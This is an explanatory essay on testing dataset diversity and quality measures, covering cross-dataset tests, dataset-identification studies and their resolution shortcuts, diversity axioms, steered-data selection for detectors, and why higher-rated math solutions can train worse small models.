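Cross-dataset testing involves training a model on one dataset and testing it on another to find differences between the two. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) credits Torralba and Efros with introducing the method in 2011 to evaluate dataset bias. According to Liu and He's *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Torralba and Efros found that models did well on the dataset they were trained on but failed to generalise to others.

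Suppose a team tries this with the cow and camel pictures and gets the following invented results.

| Training pictures | Tested on travellers' albums | Tested on farms and zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers' albums | 95% | 70% |
| Farms and zoos | 85% | 88% |

The model trained on albums drops 25 points on the other dataset, while the model trained on farms and zoos drops only 3. The farm and zoo pictures may be somewhat harder, since even the model trained on such pictures scores only 88% on them, and this could explain about 7 points of the larger drop. The rest suggests that the model learned something from the album pictures that does not carry over, possibly the grass cue. The album pictures could also lack certain breeds or follow a different rule for labelling calves. Zhao and colleagues add that the method requires datasets with matching labels.

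This is still downstream evaluation, but testing each model on both datasets makes it harder for one dataset to rank higher just because it resembles the benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues recommend testing models across datasets to check convergent validity, or agreement between measures of one concept. If models do about as well across datasets as within them, the datasets probably have similar distributions. They take this as a sign that the datasets' makers had similar ideas of diversity.

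However, a model's score can also drop only slightly between two datasets because they share a shortcut. If two teams collect pictures from travellers' albums, a model that learns the grass rule from one team's pictures will score about 95% on the other's. The small drop would show that the datasets are alike, but both could be narrow.

Checking discriminant validity can expose the problem, because a test of variety among countries should not depend on something unrelated, such as backgrounds. The teams could keep the mix of countries the same and add pictures of cows on sand. If the scores fell sharply, the earlier agreement had depended on grass. Zhao and colleagues cite the first VQA dataset as one that might fail this check. Its makers wanted varied types of questions, but the opening words of a question often revealed the answer. Someone has to suspect a cue before testing for it, though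 partial-input baselines can help to find one.

### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros also proposed a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program guesses which dataset a picture came from. If all the datasets were fair samples of the visual world, the program could do no better than chance. Liu and He's 2024 study repeats the game with modern data but does not repeat the cross-dataset tests.

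Liu and He trained a network on a million pictures from each of three large web datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It named the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 combinations of three datasets from a group of six. As a check, they divided a single dataset at random into pretend datasets, which networks could tell apart only by memorising individual pictures. The results with real datasets therefore reflect patterns that carry over to new pictures.

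These patterns need not involve what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that in Liu and He's study, twenty human experts averaged only 45.4%, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that the collections differ in the original resolution of their pictures, and that resizing the pictures to a common size leaves traces. Networks could use these traces to name the dataset even when the pictures were computer-generated patterns without real content. A network can therefore use a shortcut to do well on a test meant to reveal bias in datasets.

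Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped pictures by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained to represent a picture similarly after it is cropped or its colours are changed. The groups matched the datasets little better than chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as evidence that the datasets differ much less in content than Liu and He's result suggests.

Their method could miss real differences, though. If one collection is 60% indoor scenes and another is 40%, grouping by content would separate indoor from outdoor pictures, and each group would contain many pictures from both collections. Liu and He also trained a network without dataset labels, and a simple classifier using its features still reached 78% accuracy. Those features may have included traces of resolution, so the true difference in content probably lies between the two studies' results.

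### Judging measures by the scores they might replace

Researchers often validate a measure of data by checking whether it predicts benchmark scores. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) judges measures partly by how closely they correlate with downstream performance, along with their cost and how widely they apply. It notes that different measures correlate best in different settings.

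Testing a measure by how well it predicts benchmark scores makes sense if the goal is to predict a dataset's usefulness with little compute, but it is circular if the goal is to replace benchmark scores because they are poor evidence of diversity. If models can score well on a benchmark by using a shortcut, the measure that best predicts those scores may give higher values to data containing that shortcut. In PadChest, for example, a measure that scored datasets higher just for including both scanners would have predicted AUC well.

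Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, report that a diversity measure accounted for 15% to 42% of the variation in accuracy among models trained on twelve image datasets. They take this as evidence both that diverse data improve models and that the measure is valuable. But the correlation supports the first conclusion only if we already trust the measure, and the second only if we already know that diversity helps. They also did not control for the amount of training data, which could have affected accuracy.

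*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example. Developers need examples of bad answers, such as toxic or sycophantic ones, to train programs that detect them. The team produced such answers by steering, or adding a list of numbers to a language model's internal signals to push it towards a behaviour. They rated the answers for success (how clearly an answer showed the behaviour), coherence and diversity, then trained detectors on them.

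More steering made the answers more clearly bad but usually less varied. The table shows how well different ratings predicted the detectors' AUC. Each correlation is based on 28 training runs.

| Rating of the steered answers | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness to a source |
|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.41 | −0.57 |
| Success and coherence | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Success, coherence and variety of phrases | 0.43 | 0.27 |

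Deshpande and colleagues recommend including diversity because it made the predictions more consistent. In another 24 runs, which steered only one layer of the model at a time, the correlations were 0.62 to 0.65 when diversity was included. Only 41 of the 136 steered datasets in the two sets of runs led to better detectors than answers from ordinary prompting did, so a way to pick the good ones in advance would save a lot of training.

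This is reasonable advice on choosing useful training data, though the improvement from 0.38 to 0.43 is too small to mean much. It does not show that the phrase count measures diversity properly. The count also depends on answer length, which the team could only partly correct for.

### Testing a measure without benchmark scores

Another way to test a diversity measure is to create datasets whose diversity is known. Friedman and Dieng generated numbers in one to five separate clusters and confirmed that the Vendi Score rose with the number of clusters. Nguyen and Ploeger suggest checking whether a measure can distinguish real datasets known to differ.

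Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, instead set out three axioms, or rules that any good measure should obey:

- Monotonicity: if some items move further apart and none move closer together, diversity must rise.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an item unlike any other in the collection must raise diversity.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the distances between items must not make the score jump.

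None of the 14 existing measures they examined obeys all three. Average distance, for example, breaks the uniqueness rule. For sixteen points in a square with sides of length 1, the average is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on top of one another at each corner. Spreading the points across the square lowers it to 0.71.

The Vendi Score breaks both the monotonicity and uniqueness rules. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three items on a circle and measure the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between them. Moving the third item slightly further from the other two should raise diversity, but the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The third item is already more than a right angle away from the first, and the move brings it closer to the point directly opposite. Reversing an item's direction doesn't change the eigenvalues used to compute the score, so items in nearly opposite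 directions count as less varied than items at right angles. The fall is only about 1% and the example is artificial, so it doesn't show that the Vendi Score often ranks real datasets wrongly.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two measures that obey all three axioms. Both are NP-hard to compute, so they are impractical for large datasets, though they may work for a hundred items.

The axioms avoid the circularity but cover only part of the problem. They apply to collections of equal size, so they do not specify how diversity should change as a dataset grows. They also take the distances between items as given, so a measure could satisfy all three and still count differences in background as variety among cows.

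### When higher-rated data train worse models

Direct measures of quality can mislead too. Developers often train small language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and use a reward model, which rates how good an answer is, to choose the solutions. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher-rated solutions make better training data.

They took about 34,000 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, solved in at least one of eight attempts, then trained that model on different solutions to those problems. Some solutions were the model's own, and others came from NuminaMath, an existing collection, or from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. They also used versions of the small model's solutions that GPT-5.2 had repaired. In two further versions, GPT-5.2 or a larger Qwen model repaired the solutions while imitating the small model's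 style.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning and after dynamic fine-tuning, which the team used for most experiments. Perplexity measures how poorly the small model predicted each set of solutions before training on them.

| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy, dynamic | Accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02 | 23.26 |
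| Repaired by GPT-5.2 in the small model's style | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.21 | – |
| From NuminaMath | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28 | 16.72 |
| Repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06 | 19.60 |
| The small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06 | 22.74 |
| Repaired by the larger Qwen model in the small model's style | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.12 | – |

With dynamic fine-tuning, the solutions with the highest reward score produced the least accurate model, and those with the lowest score produced the most accurate one. Qian and colleagues argue that a stronger model fixes errors but also writes in a way that is hard for a small model to learn from. GPT-5.2, for example, packed equations together more densely. The style-matched repairs support this explanation, because they kept the corrections and led to better results than the ordinary repairs. One style-matched version had both the second-highest reward score and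 the second-highest accuracy, which shows that a high score is not harmful in itself.

The paradox is weaker with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on GPT-5.2's solutions then gave slightly better results than training on the small model's own, although the NuminaMath solutions, which also had a higher reward score, gave much worse results. Dynamic fine-tuning gives less weight to words to which the model assigns a low probability, so it may put unfamiliar solutions at a disadvantage. The tests also used only problems the small model could already solve, not the harder ones where a stronger model's solutions might help most. The team found a similar pattern with three other models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but did not test larger models or other subjects.

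Perplexity predicted the results of dynamic fine-tuning much better than the reward score did. But it measures how well the data suit a particular model, and a different model would assign high perplexity to different solutions. It also failed to predict the results of ordinary fine-tuning, where the solutions with the highest perplexity gave the best results. To decide which solutions to buy, a developer would still have to train the intended model on a sample of each, using the intended method, and test it on problems like those it will face.
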